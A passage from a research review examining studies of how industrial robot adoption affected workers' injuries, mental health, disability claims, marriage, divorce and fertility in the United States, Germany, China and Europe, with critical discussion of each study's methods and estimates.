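Ang and colleagues studied hospital stays of all kinds among patients aged 18 to 65, using a yearly sample of a fifth of American community hospitals. Total admissions fell slightly where robot exposure rose. But after they controlled for local population size, the fall was about 0.6% for 10% more robots, which can't be distinguished from zero.

Stays for despair-related conditions, which here include alcohol abuse, drug abuse and suicide attempts, also fell by around 1%. That estimate isn't statistically significant either, and it combines opposite movements at different ages:

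- At ages 18 to 24, 10% more robots went with 4.3% fewer despair-related stays and 4.8% fewer stays for injuries.
- At ages 45 to 54, stays for opioid abuse rose by 3.2% and stays for suicide attempts by 1.7%.
- At ages 55 to 65, those two rose by 1.4% and 1.5%, while stays for injuries still fell, by 1%.

Some of these results may be flukes, but the rise in hospital stays for opioids at ages 45 to 54 deserves more weight than most because earlier evidence from death records also involved that age group and drugs. Ang and colleagues checked whether each outcome was already changing before 1996 in the areas that later gained the most robots. They found signs of this only for suicide attempts, so that result deserves less weight.

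The improvement among the young is harder to interpret. Ang and colleagues suggest that young workers adapt more easily to new technology, and many may have started out in safer jobs than their parents had. But young adults who lost insurance may also have stayed out of hospital even when they were ill. Some young adults also moved away. Areas with more robots lost population relative to other places, and although the researchers control for how many people of each age and sex remained, they cannot control for the health of those who left.

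### Bad days and poor health

Surveys include people who never enter a hospital. The federal Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System is a telephone survey of several hundred thousand adults a year. Respondents report on how many of the past 30 days their mental health was not good, and the average between 2005 and 2011 was 3.7 days. Gihleb and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure added 0.56 days, an increase of 14.9%, with a 95% range of about 7% to 23%.

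The actual rise in exposure over those years implies an increase of 4%, or about one more day of poor mental health every six or seven months. An average increase of 0.56 days could mean about half a day for everyone, or a whole month of poor mental health for one person in 54 and no change for the rest. The paper also finds more drug and alcohol deaths in the same areas, so some people were probably much worse off.

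In *Does the rise of robotic technology make people healthier?*, Gunadi and Ryu (2021) found the opposite pattern in a second survey, the monthly Current Population Survey of households, which is also used to calculate the unemployment rate. Across American cities, 10% more robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 10% fewer low-skilled people (roughly, those with little formal education) reporting poor health.

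This effect is suspiciously large. If it were linear, doubling the number of robots would eliminate poor health among the low-skilled. It can therefore hold only for small differences between cities, if at all, and it has several possible explanations.

Less physical strain is the explanation with the most support. Gunadi and Ryu found that a 10% increase in robots was associated with a 1.5% decrease in physical work by low-skilled workers, and injury records also indicate that work became less punishing. But a 1.5% fall in physical work would produce a 10% fall in poor health only if the work that disappeared had been extraordinarily harmful, and Gunadi and Ryu say that reduced strain explains only part of the result. An earlier version of their paper (Gunadi and Ryu, 2020) gave a reduction in unhealthy behaviour as another partial explanation. That is hard to reconcile with the increase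 in drug and alcohol deaths, unless most people's habits improved while a minority's became much worse.

People moving away could also change the averages. Robots affected where low-skilled immigrants lived much more than where low-skilled natives lived, which changed the mix of residents in exposed cities. But migration could explain the fall in poor health in the survey only if less healthy people left, and the people who move are usually healthier. Their leaving could help explain the rise in death rates, but not the fall in poor health.

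A changed mix of jobs is harder to separate from reduced strain. If a city loses foundry jobs and gains shop jobs, the average worker lifts less even though no job became easier. Workers who moved into the shops may have healthier backs but lower pay, and a single question about general health combines both effects.

### Disability applications

Applications for disability benefits should reflect both physical wear and lost work. The United States has two main programmes. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) pays people who have worked long enough to qualify and can no longer work because of a disability. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays disabled people who have very little money, whatever their work history.

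Robots at first increased applications for disability benefits. *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability* attributes 22% of the rise in SSI applications and 12% of the rise in SSDI applications between 2000 and 2007 to robots. The government denied most of the additional applications, so the number of people receiving benefits rose much less than the number applying.

The eligibility rules probably explain this. Both programmes require a medical condition that prevents substantial work, and losing a job is not enough to qualify. Someone with a bad back may manage for years in a familiar job, then find after a layoff that no one else will hire them. That person has good reason to apply but may not be disabled enough to qualify. The additional applications are therefore better evidence of lost work than of worsening health. Some claims succeeded, since Acemoglu and Restrepo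 found more people drawing disability benefits in exposed areas.

In later years the relationship reversed. SSDI applications began to fall sharply nationwide in 2010. In *Automation and the Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance Applications*, El Cheikh Taha, Nunley and colleagues found that applications fell more between 2005 and 2019 in areas with more robots. The effect was largest at ages 35 to 54, smaller at 55 to 64 and absent among younger adults. A summary of the project, under the same title, attributes about a third of the national decline to automation of all kinds. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* also concludes that robots reduced the programme's costs, and argues that studies of displacement alone miss this saving.

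Safer work could explain the reversal. Workers whose backs and shoulders wear out more slowly need disability benefits less, but this would take years to show up in claims, whereas a layoff can prompt an application within months. Gunadi and Ryu also found less work disability among low-skilled people, which fits this explanation.

But there are two reasons to doubt that safer work explains all of the fall in disability applications. First, one of the robot measures that El Cheikh Taha and colleagues use is the level of exposure in 2005, which they compare with the change in applications over the next fourteen years. Robots had been raising applications in exposed areas until about 2005, so part of the later fall may be a return to normal after the displaced workers had applied.

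The other problem is that El Cheikh Taha and colleagues divide each age group's applications by an area's whole population rather than by the number of people in that age group. The large baby-boom generation was moving from the 35–54 group into the next one in these years, so this ratio would have changed even if people of a given age had stayed equally likely to apply. It did fall in about 97% of areas for the younger group and rise in 72% for the older. This biases the robot estimate only if areas more exposed to robots aged differently from others, which is quite possible in places that were losing people.

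### Why the records disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the datasets cover different people. Injury records include only people who still have jobs. A welder who loses his job can no longer affect the injury rate, but he may still answer a telephone survey, and his death will still be recorded. Both sets of records could therefore be accurate if robots made work safer for people who kept their jobs but harmed those who lost them.

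The studies also differ in their controls. Ang and colleagues hold the local unemployment rate and the share of manufacturing jobs constant when they estimate the effect of robots on hospital stays. If robots damage mental health by putting people out of work, these controls remove part of the damage from the estimate. Gihleb and colleagues do not control for unemployment in their main analysis, and they find worse mental health among adults as a whole. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the hospital estimate is closer to the effect of robots in a place where unemployment did not change.

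The remaining results fit fairly well with a distinction between physical strain and workers' prospects. Injuries, hospital stays for injuries and the amount of physical work fell as robot use increased. Hospital stays for backache were an exception and did not detectably change, although few people with a bad back are admitted. Measures that depend more on prospects worsened, especially in middle age, when a displaced worker has decades of experience in one trade and many years to go before retirement. If AI takes over office jobs, it would bring few of the physical benefits that partly offset the harm from robots.

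It is still unclear why disability applications fell most among people aged 35–54 when overdoses had earlier risen among people of about that age. These may have been different people, some physically healthier and others out of work, or the same people, first displaced and later recovered. Records of whole areas cannot distinguish these explanations, which would require following individual workers over many years. Gihleb and colleagues did this only for Germany, where disability fell and mental health did not detectably worsen.

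## Evidence from Germany, China and the rest of Europe

By interviewing the same people every year, researchers avoid mistaking a change in who lives in an area for a change in health. They can check whether a worker's health changed more in the years when robot use in their industry grew faster. Anything fixed about the worker, such as a childhood illness or a gloomy temperament, doesn't affect this comparison.

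The method can miss harm when people stop answering surveys, because those who lose a job or fall ill may be the most likely to stop. It can also miss harm to neighbours, because these studies usually compare workers in industries with many robots to workers in industries with few. If a plant's decline also hurts the barber across the road, comparing the plant worker with the barber understates the harm to both.

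Surveys are also too small to detect extra deaths. The German sample that Gihleb and colleagues used has 6,228 people. If mortality in that sample had risen by the 8 deaths per 100,000 that O'Brien and colleagues estimated for middle-aged American men, there would have been about one extra death every two years.

### Two readings of one German survey

The two main German studies both use data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual household survey that began in 1984. Their conclusions about mental health differ.

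Gihleb and colleagues assigned each person who took part in 1994 to the industry they worked in that year, then tracked that industry's robots per 1,000 workers up to 2016. Holding the industry fixed matters because a worker who moved to a bakery to avoid robots would otherwise be counted as unaffected by them. When exposure rose by one standard deviation, the share of people with a disability fell by 0.3 percentage points from 6.4%, and the share in very physical occupations fell by 0.8 points from 21%. Neither satisfaction with work and life nor the share in psychologically demanding occupations changed detectably.

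A worker's industry in 1994 might still reflect their health at the time, so the researchers also tried a measure based on earlier schooling and training. German children enter one of three school tracks at about age ten, fewer than 2% change track later, and many go on to train for a particular occupation. The researchers used that occupation to estimate how likely each person was to end up in each industry, then averaged the robot numbers across industries, weighted by those likelihoods. The physical benefits were larger on this measure. Disability fell by 1.5 points and very physical work by 2.7 points, though both estimates are significant only at the lenient 10% level. Satisfaction with work rose by almost 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

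These effects correspond to a change in exposure of about 18 robots per 1,000 workers, judging by the paper's conversions, whereas a standard deviation in the American data was 1.34. The German figure is much larger because exposure is measured by industry, and car plants have many robots while shops have none. For the average rise over the period, 5.6 robots per 1,000 workers, the estimates imply that disability fell by 9% and very physical work by 5%.

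These measures cannot support a description as strong as "no significant effects on mental health." The score for psychological burden is assigned to the occupation, not the person, so an assembler who lies awake worrying about robots keeps the same score as long as he remains an assembler. Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer (2020), in *Does robotization affect job quality?*, raise a similar objection about work intensity, noting that the German data capture only moves between occupations, while much of the change in what people do happens within them.

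Life satisfaction is a personal measure, though, and the main estimate for it is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.01 points per standard deviation. This is evidence against widespread misery among the people in the sample, but the sample seems to include few people without work. Of its 64,358 yearly observations, 98% include an answer about satisfaction with work, so nearly everyone must have had a job when interviewed, and the people whom robots harmed most could have been missing.

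In *Are they coming for us?* (2024), Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner compared individuals' mental health within manufacturing and found that it deteriorated as robot use increased.

| | Gihleb and colleagues | *Are they coming for us?* |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | All industries, already in the survey in 1994 | 14 manufacturing industries |
| Years | 1994–2016 | 2002–2018 |
| Exposure | Robots in the person's 1994 industry, or in the industries their training led to | Robots in the person's manufacturing industry |
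| Step to isolate cause | Industry or training fixed in advance | Instrumental variable |
| Mental health measure | Burden of the occupation; satisfaction with work and life | The person's own mental health |
| Result | No detectable change | Worse mental health |

*Are they coming for us?* (Abeliansky and Beulmann, 2019), an earlier version of the second study, found that a 10% increase in robots per worker was associated with a fall in mental health of 0.59% of a standard deviation. This is a small effect: if an industry doubled its robots, a typical worker would move from the 50th percentile of mental health to about the 48th.

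Abeliansky and Beulmann also apply the estimate to the rubber and plastics industry, where robots per worker rose by about 2,000%, and get a fall of 118% of a standard deviation. This is hard to believe, because it would put the average worker in that industry about as low as the worst-off 12% had been before. The calculation assumes that every robot does as much harm as the first few did. If each successive 10% increase has the same effect instead, a 2,000% rise amounts to about 32 such increases, and the fall is 19% of a standard deviation.

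The two published results conflict less than they seem to, because mental health could easily decline slightly among factory workers while life satisfaction stays unchanged among workers in general. Abeliansky and colleagues have the better measure of mental health, so robots most likely did some harm to the mental health of German factory workers, though the harm was probably mild for most of them.

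It is much less clear which workers suffered most. In the 2019 version, the effect was largest among younger workers and those in mid-level occupations. In the 2024 version, which used four more years of data and a coarser division of industries, it was largest among workers close to retirement and those in low-skilled occupations. Because the result changed this much between versions of the same study, neither answer deserves much confidence.

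The 2024 study traces most of the harm to worries about job security and a weaker sense of achievement. The weaker sense of achievement surprised the researchers because robots might have relieved people of monotonous tasks, according to *Humans vs. machines?* (2024), a summary from WU Vienna, where two of them work. They suggest that workers felt less connection between their effort and the finished product. This kind of analysis can't fully establish that robots cause harm in these two ways, because someone who is becoming depressed for other reasons may also start to worry about their job and take less pride in it. But people can experience both while still employed, so this sort of harm can occur even where robots cause no layoffs.

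### Why robots did not cause mass job loss in Germany

Robots reduced employment in the areas of the United States most exposed to them. Germany has more robots per worker but fared better, and *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard explanation. In Gihleb and colleagues' summary, manufacturing jobs declined, but new jobs in services made up for them. Most of the shift came from young people starting out in services instead of factories, and few established workers had to switch. Among manufacturing workers who retrained, those more exposed to robots had a lower risk of unemployment. Antón and colleagues cite the same research for the idea that workers whose tasks go to robots can move up to more skilled tasks at the same firm.

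Retraining may not fully explain this. Employers choose whom to retrain, and they have reason to choose people they already meant to keep. Growth in services also accounted for much of it, and a retraining scheme cannot produce that growth by itself.

This account also helps explain why a survey of established workers found so little distress. If young people bore the adjustment, any harm fell on those who would have taken factory jobs in 2005 but found none on offer. Most of them are missing from the survey's sample, which begins with workers in 1994. They may have done well in services, but Gihleb and colleagues' main results provide little evidence about them.

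### China: two surveys and several answers

China is now by far the largest buyer of industrial robots, with 54% of the world's installations in 2024 (Yuan and Wang, 2026, *Industrial robots and worker health in China*). Most of the Chinese surveys follow individuals, but researchers mainly use them to compare each city with itself over time, so changes in who lives or works in a city can still affect the results.

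*Pain or Anxiety?* (Liu, Luo and Seamans, 2023) found that greater exposure to robots improved manufacturing workers' physical health but increased their stress. The data on physical health come from six rounds of a survey between 2000 and 2015, which covered 52 cities and their surroundings. In a typical four-week period, 96 of every 1,000 workers were ill or injured. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, apparently about 1.2 robots per 1,000 workers, lowered that to about 88. Muscle pain, rashes and coughs became less common.

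To isolate the effect of robots, Liu and colleagues then used robot adoption in Japan as an instrumental variable. The estimated fall in illness and injury more than doubled, but the fall in muscle pain disappeared. This counts against the explanation that robots spared people heavy work, because lighter work should relieve muscle pain first. The estimated fall in coughing tripled. Cleaner factory air could explain this, but so could anything else that improved breathing in the same cities, although the researchers control for local air quality.

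The stress result comes from a second survey, which covered different people and ran from 2010 to 2016. Stress rose by 0.045 points on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to one worker in 22 moving up by a full point. This estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Among older workers, stress rose by 0.08 points, nearly twice as much, and the evidence was much clearer.

Yuan and Wang used the same second survey up to 2022, with 285 cities, and also included workers outside manufacturing. *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used only the survey's 2014 round and measured "industrial AI" as the density of industrial robots. The table gives the change for one standard deviation of exposure within each study, so it shows the size of each effect but not whether robots had a larger effect in one study than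 in another.

| Study and workers | Outcome | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, manufacturing | Ill or injured in past four weeks | 9.6% | −0.7 points |
| | Stress (1–5, higher is worse) | 1.73 | +0.045 |
| Yuan and Wang, manufacturing | Health worse than a year ago | 19% | +2.1 points |
| | Recently diagnosed chronic disease | 6.6% | +0.5 points |
| | Mental health (1–4, higher is better) | 2.62 | −0.005 |
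| Yuan and Wang, other sectors | Health worse than a year ago | 19% | +1.9 points |
| | Recently diagnosed chronic disease | 6.6% | −0.6 points |
| | Mental health (1–4, higher is better) | 2.62 | +0.005 |
| Yang and colleagues, all employed people | Freedom from low mood (1–5, higher is better) | 4.27 | +0.06 |

The mental health effect of 0.005 points, which Yuan and Wang describe as significant, is equivalent to only one worker in about 200 moving by one point. The physical effects are large enough to matter. In manufacturing, chronic disease rose by 1.6 points among men and fell by 1.1 among women, so the estimates for the whole sector combine opposite changes. The harm was greatest in mid-skilled occupations such as machine operation, where much of the work is routine.

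Outside manufacturing, more people felt their health had worsened, but fewer had a chronic disease. Yuan and Wang suggest that displaced factory workers competed for service jobs while higher productivity improved conditions in other ways. They treat this as only suggestive, because other changes in the same cities could produce the same pattern.

The disagreement over physical health is more troubling. As a check, Yuan and Wang used the same health survey as Liu and colleagues, and the same question about illness or injury in the past four weeks. They found that robots made illness *more* common among manufacturing workers, by 1.3 points for each unit of exposure. The two teams measured exposure and defined manufacturing workers differently, and they probably used different years. None of these differences obviously explains why the estimates have opposite signs. Until someone reconciles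 the estimates, it is unsafe to say whether robots improved or damaged the physical health of Chinese factory workers.

The mental health results are easier to interpret. Two studies, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Yuan and Wang, follow the same cities over time and find that factory workers' mental health got worse. Yang and colleagues compare different cities in a single year and find that people in cities with more robots felt better, which they attribute to higher wages and shorter hours. *Green workspace and urban health* links robots to less depression and better self-rated health in another Chinese survey.

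Cities with many robots tend to be prosperous manufacturing centres near the coast. Yang and colleagues control for local income, wages and unemployment, which removes some of this advantage but probably not all of it. They also calculate their margins of error as though each of 7,731 people had a separate level of exposure to robots, when everyone in a city shares the same one, so their results look more certain than they are. Their sample includes only people with jobs. The comparisons over time are more convincing, though they point to a small decline.

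### The test of Chinese institutions

China's household registration system, the *hukou*, classes people as agricultural or non-agricultural and ties many public services and insurance programmes to that status. A city factory worker with agricultural registration often has weaker protection than a coworker with non-agricultural registration. Comparing the two groups is a promising way to study the effects of institutions, because they live in the same country and can work in the same factory.

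Yuan and Wang estimated the effects separately for production and transport workers in each group, and the estimates were similar. For each unit of exposure, the share of people whose health had held steady or improved fell by 0.58 points in the agricultural group and by 0.54 in the other. The effects on chronic disease were 0.18 and 0.15 points. Yuan and Wang found statistically significant harm only among those with agricultural registration and concluded that the registration system amplifies the damage from robots, but the differences between the groups are too small to support that conclusion.

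The second group's results are not statistically significant because they are extremely imprecise. The true effect in that group could be anything from a sizeable benefit to several times the harm in the first group. To show that registration matters, Yuan and Wang would have to test the difference between the groups, which is very small on two of the three outcomes.

Their result on medical insurance is somewhat stronger, because here they do test a difference. Among workers with agricultural registration, insurance offset about a fifth of the effect on self-assessed health and all of the effect on chronic disease. However, insured workers probably also had steadier jobs and better employers, either of which could have protected them.

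### Work pace and safety in the rest of Europe

Antón and colleagues studied how robots affected the jobs that remained. They compared 80 regions in 12 European Union countries between 1995 and 2005, using a survey of working conditions and covering only private-sector employees in manufacturing, mining, utilities and construction. They scored three aspects of work from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). To isolate the effect of robots, they used robot adoption in South Korea as an instrument for adoption in Europe.

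One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the score for work intensity by between 4 and 6 points, where a lower score means tighter deadlines, faster work and less control over the pace. The effect is large, since regions typically differed from the average by about 6 points. Skills and discretion did not detectably change, nor did physical conditions such as noise, fumes and heavy loads. Employment did not fall either, so the extra pressure was not simply the result of layoffs changing the makeup of the workforce.

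The true effect on work pace may be smaller than estimated. The average region gained 1.3 robots per 1,000 workers, so the average score should have dropped by roughly 6 or 7 points over the decade. But the published version of *Does robotization affect job quality?* reports that it hardly moved, from 55.5 to 55.7. If the estimate is right, something else must have raised the score by about as much. The regional scores are also noisy, because each is based on about 32 people (7,764 workers spread over 80 regions and three rounds of interviews).

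Antón and colleagues also recorded whether people said that work caused them stress or anxiety. Over the decade, the share reporting stress fell from 29% to 20%, while the share reporting anxiety rose from 4.5% to 6.3%. These averages cover all regions, regardless of robot use, so they do not estimate the effect of robots. They also may not reflect real trends, because the share of workers who said that work affected their health at all fell from 64% to 35% in five years, a drop so steep that it looks more like a change in how people answered than a change in working life.

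The lack of improvement in the physical environment is surprising, because workplace injuries fell in the United States and disability fell in Germany. There may have been gains in some places that do not show up in the average. De Simone and colleagues (2025) found safety gains only in high-tech sectors and in countries with strong worker protection. If that is right, robots make work safer only when employers also reorganise the work around them, and where workers have little say, a firm may take the whole benefit as higher output.

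### What the country differences suggest about institutions

These results suggest that robots do less harm where existing workers keep their jobs. Employment fell and drug deaths rose in the United States, while established workers in Germany mostly kept their jobs and the only evidence of harm there is a modest decline in mental health. Gihleb and colleagues favour this explanation. Retraining, job protection and health insurance that continues after a layoff are all plausible reasons why a country might see results like Germany's.

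Differences other than worker protection could also explain why the results for Germany and the United States differ. Germany had growing service employment to absorb new workers, and it did not have an American-style wave of opioid prescribing. Each of these explanations fits the evidence as well as worker protection does, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate them. Evidence from China adds little because the Chinese studies disagree with one another. Two teams used the same survey to study the same question and got opposite answers, so the gap between Germany and the United States may reflect differences in research methods as much as differences in law.

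Researchers have also measured different things in each place. The worst American results come from death certificates, while the German ones come from interviews with people who were nearly all employed. Someone who had only America's injury logs and its household survey of self-rated health would have concluded that robots were good for Americans too. Gihleb and colleagues had no German data on causes of death, and their panel would have been too small to use such data. A study of German death records by region, built like the American ones, would show whether Germany avoided these deaths or existing studies missed them.

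## Marriage, divorce, births and children

Falling pay and insecure work can also change whether people marry, stay together and have children. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) provides the main American evidence. It tracks changes within 741 commuting zones between 2005 and 2016, using data on the marital status, births and incomes of people aged 16 to 50 from the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey.

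Their exposure measure follows Acemoglu and Restrepo's, with robot adoption in nine European countries as the instrument. They matched each year's data on families to robot exposure two years earlier, because people need time to react and a pregnancy takes most of a year.

### American families in areas with more robots

The table shows how much each outcome changes with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (1.90 robots per 1,000 workers). The 95% ranges are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures. The last column gives the estimates from the study's first version, as summarised in *How the rise of industrial robots affects family behavior* (2019), an article from IZA, a German labour-economics institute.

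| Outcome | Average | Change in points | Change as % of average | 95% range | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 41.2% | −0.4 | −1% | −3% to +1% | −4% |
| Divorced | 9.8% | +0.9 | +9% | +5% to +13% | +5% |
| Living with an unmarried partner | 3.9% | +0.4 | +10% | +5% to +15% | +13% |
| Gave birth in the past year (all women) | 5.9% | 0.0 | 0% | −7% to +7% | no effect |
| Gave birth and married (of all women) | 3.3% | −0.4 | −12% | −21% to −3% | −15% |
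| Gave birth and unmarried (of all women) | 1.9% | +0.3 | +15% | +3% to +27% | +20% |

Robot exposure rose by about 1.1 robots per 1,000 workers over the period, a little over half a standard deviation. The estimates therefore imply that robots raised the divorced share by about 5%, lowered births within marriage by 7% and raised births outside marriage by 9%.

Every estimate kept its sign between versions, and Anelli and colleagues report the same directions in their 2024 journal article. But although both versions cover the same years, the divorce estimate nearly doubled and the marriage estimate shrank to a quarter of its original size. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size.

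The 9% increase is in the share of people who were divorced when surveyed, not in the number of couples who divorced that year, so it can also reflect fewer divorced people remarrying. Among people aged 30 to 50, the married share fell and the divorced share rose by the same amount, 1.3 percentage points. The change in that age group therefore seems to have come from marriages ending or divorced people not remarrying, rather than from more people never marrying.

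The results for younger people are harder to believe. On average, only 0.8% of 15- to 19-year-olds were married, yet the married share *rose* by 0.7 percentage points. Robots are very unlikely to have nearly doubled teenage marriage, so something else was probably changing in these areas too.

Part of the shift in births may also reflect how mothers were classified, because a woman who has a child while married and divorces before the interview counts as an unmarried mother. Anelli and colleagues also found 21% more children among unmarried women aged 45 and over, but women of that age rarely give birth, so robots installed two years earlier can't explain those children. More likely, mothers who had been married were now counted as unmarried. Divorce explains much less of the rise among women under 30, because only about 2% of people that age were divorced. Most of the additional births outside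 marriage were to women living without a partner.

The family results hold up when Anelli and colleagues exclude electronics (the industry that most influences the estimates), control for Chinese imports, or include only people living in the state where they were born. They also find that families in the areas that later gained the most robots were not already changing in the same direction between 1980 and 1990, but this test is less reassuring because that decade ended fifteen years before the family data begin.

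### Men's earnings and the gain from marriage

Anelli and colleagues explain these changes by a fall in what men bring to a marriage. They draw on two older theories:

- The economist Gary Becker argued that couples gain from marriage partly because the higher earner can specialise in paid work and the other partner in the home. If men's pay falls towards women's, there is less to gain.
- The sociologist William Julius Wilson emphasised men's absolute position. When factory jobs disappear, fewer men can help support a family, whatever women earn.

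In the American data, an increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure lowered men's incomes by 5.8% and women's by 1.6%, though the fall for women was not statistically significant. The ratio of men's average income to women's fell by 4.2%, from about 1.57 to 1.50. The share of women in the labour force rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share of men hardly changed.

Employment also rose, by 3.2 points among men and 3.7 among women, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo found a decline for earlier years. Anelli and colleagues attribute the rise to new jobs in services. Recovery from the 2008–09 recession, which had hit factory towns hard, could also have contributed. The family changes in this study accompanied lower pay for men but no fall in their employment, so they are only indirect evidence about displacement.

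Changes in men's relative pay also don't seem to explain the whole effect on divorce. Anelli and colleagues report how family outcomes usually change with the ratio of men's to women's income within an area. Their estimates imply that a fall in the ratio from 1.57 to 1.50 would go with a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the divorced share, but they attribute a rise of 0.9 points to robots. Survey error in local incomes probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is, but perhaps not by enough to account for a ninefold difference.

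*When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) offers a stronger test of the mechanism, using competition from Chinese imports instead of robots. It covers 722 commuting zones from 1990 to 2014. Some industries employed mostly men and others mostly women, so the study could estimate the effects of import threats to men's jobs separately from threats to women's jobs. The table shows the effect of one unit of import competition, roughly what the average area experienced in a decade.

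| Outcome | All import competition | Competition in men's jobs | Competition in women's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married | −0.95 points | −3.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers aged 18–39 who are unmarried | +0.5 points | +3.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Children in poverty | +0.6 points | +2.1 points | −1.1 points (not significant) |

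Threats to women's jobs increased marriage and births, which would be surprising if hard times in general put people off marriage. Becker's theory predicts the increase in marriage, because the difference between partners' earnings grew. Wilson's theory doesn't obviously predict it, since it concerns only men's position. However, men gained a little factory work in areas where imports hit women's industries, so their absolute position may also have improved, and Autor and colleagues say they cannot cleanly separate the two theories. Whichever is right, the effect of AI on marriage could depend on whether it displaces more men or more women.

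The import study supports the idea that men's earnings affect marriage, but it doesn't confirm that robots cause divorce. Import competition raised the share of young women who had never married by 1.2 percentage points. It slightly lowered the shares who were divorced, separated or widowed and who lived with an unmarried partner. Robots, by contrast, raised the share living with an unmarried partner. Autor and colleagues studied younger adults, which may explain some of the difference. Import competition also left fewer young men in the affected areas, partly because more of them died, and more of those who remained were neither working nor studying.

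### Birth rates in Europe

Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz (2023), in *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries*, looked for effects on births in Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom, Czechia and Poland. They compared regions within each country, mostly between 1997 and 2017, and combined Czechia and Poland because each has few regions.

Robots had a detectable effect on total fertility (the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates) only in Italy, where one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered it by about 0.012 children per woman, or just under 1%. That estimate is significant only at the lenient 10% level. These small effects fit the American finding that total births did not change. But the European study did not separate births by the mother's marital status, so it could not have detected a shift from married to unmarried mothers.

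Matysiak and colleagues expected births to fall most where men held most of the factory jobs. The results fit that prediction in the UK and, weakly, in Czechia and Poland. But in Germany, France and Italy, births fell more where women had held a larger share of factory jobs. The researchers suggest that women there left manufacturing sooner than men and ended up in insecure service work. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They also ran 175 regressions, so some of these patterns probably arose by chance.

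Births fell more in German and Italian regions with less-educated populations, where robots threaten more people's jobs. *Robots, jobs, and optimal fertility timing* (Costanzo, 2025) studied 59 regions in seven European countries and found that robots had no overall effect on the age at which women have their first child. But women had children earlier in regions with many low-skilled or many highly skilled women, and later in regions where mid-level skills were common.

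Costanzo traces this mainly to women's own job prospects, since robots changed young women's employment much more than men's. A woman who expects her career to improve has reason to have a child soon, before time away from work becomes more expensive. This explanation does not involve men's value as husbands, so the American mechanism may not apply in much of Europe.

### Training, debt and tutoring in China

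Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, followed Chinese workers and their households from 2010 to 2016, starting with people aged 16 to 59 who had wage jobs outside farming. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure lowered the chance of being in work by about 6 percentage points, from 81%. People who kept their jobs earned less per hour but worked longer, so their annual pay did not detectably change. The estimated increase in hours was 14% in this working paper and 8% in the journal version, *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024).

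Households adjusted in several ways:

- **Training:** The share of workers who had taken technical or work-related training in the past year rose by 1.4 points, from about 4%. Younger workers accounted for the increase. Political training, which teaches no job skills, did not change.
- **Early retirement:** This rose by half, but only from 0.4% to 0.6% of workers.
- **Borrowing:** The share of households with debts other than a mortgage rose by 1.9 points, from 19.5%. Spending and savings did not detectably change.
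- **Children's education:** The share of children in tutoring or other after-school classes rose by 4.3 points, from 17.6%, mostly because of classes in subjects such as maths and English.

Borrowing probably helped families maintain their spending, as Giuntella and colleagues suggest, but households that look unharmed after a few years could still have to cut back when the debts fall due.

Children also saw their parents on about 0.4 more days a week, apparently because parents took over care from grandparents. Time with parents is probably good for most children, although some of these parents may have been at home because they had lost their jobs. The benefit of the extra classes is less clear. If parents pay for tutoring mainly to help their children outrank others, much of the advantage disappears when other families do the same.

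Workers of childbearing age had 1.2% fewer children, or about one fewer child for every 77 workers. Chinese law still limited family size in most of these years, so families elsewhere might have reacted differently.

Giuntella and colleagues found no effect on marriage or divorce, but their divorce estimate is too imprecise to contradict the American result. Under 1% of the people who were married in 2010 had divorced by the average interview, and the margin of error is about a quarter of that figure in either direction, so a 9% rise would fit easily within it. *Crisis or New Norm?*, a conference paper from August 2026, relates robot density in Chinese provinces to marriage and births using 53,230 observations, which may allow a more precise answer.

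### Which changes are losses

The narrower income gap between American men and women should not count as a separate cost or benefit. The gap narrowed because men's pay fell more than women's, and estimates of lost wages already include the men's lost pay.

Divorce is harder to classify. A woman with better job prospects may leave a marriage she would otherwise have put up with, and she is probably better off, though her husband may not be. But money worries or heavy drinking could also end a marriage both partners had wanted to keep. These cases look the same in data on marital status.

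There is some evidence for each. Anelli and colleagues found that cohabiting women were more likely to have a partner with more education than themselves, which they interpret as women choosing better partners. Gihleb and colleagues found worse mental health and more drug deaths in exposed areas in some of the same years, so strain probably broke up some couples as well. Some, but not all, of the additional divorces should therefore probably be counted as harm.

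Similarly, having fewer children is a loss to people who wanted more and could not afford them, but not to people who came to want fewer. The Italian and Chinese estimates do not show which happened. The question hardly applies to the United States, where total births did not detectably change.

Children have the strongest claim to be considered harmed, because they do not choose their parents' circumstances. None of these robot studies measured children's health, child maltreatment or violence between parents, and there appears to be no study of robots and birth weight. Anelli and colleagues call for research on children's well-being. They mention concerns that children do worse when their parents live together unmarried. But such couples also tend to be poorer, so simply comparing their children with those of married parents would exaggerate the effect of marriage.

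In the import study, lost income seems to have raised child poverty more than changes in family structure did. In 1990, 9% of American children in married-couple households were poor, compared with 47% of those living with a single parent who had no partner. But one unit of import competition moved only 0.3% of children into single-parent homes of this kind. If poverty rates within each type of household had stayed at their 1990 levels, all the changes in household type would have raised child poverty by about 0.1 percentage points. The estimated rise was 0.6 points, so most of it probably came from families whose structure stayed the same but who had less money.

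## Plant closures, import competition, layoffs and recessions

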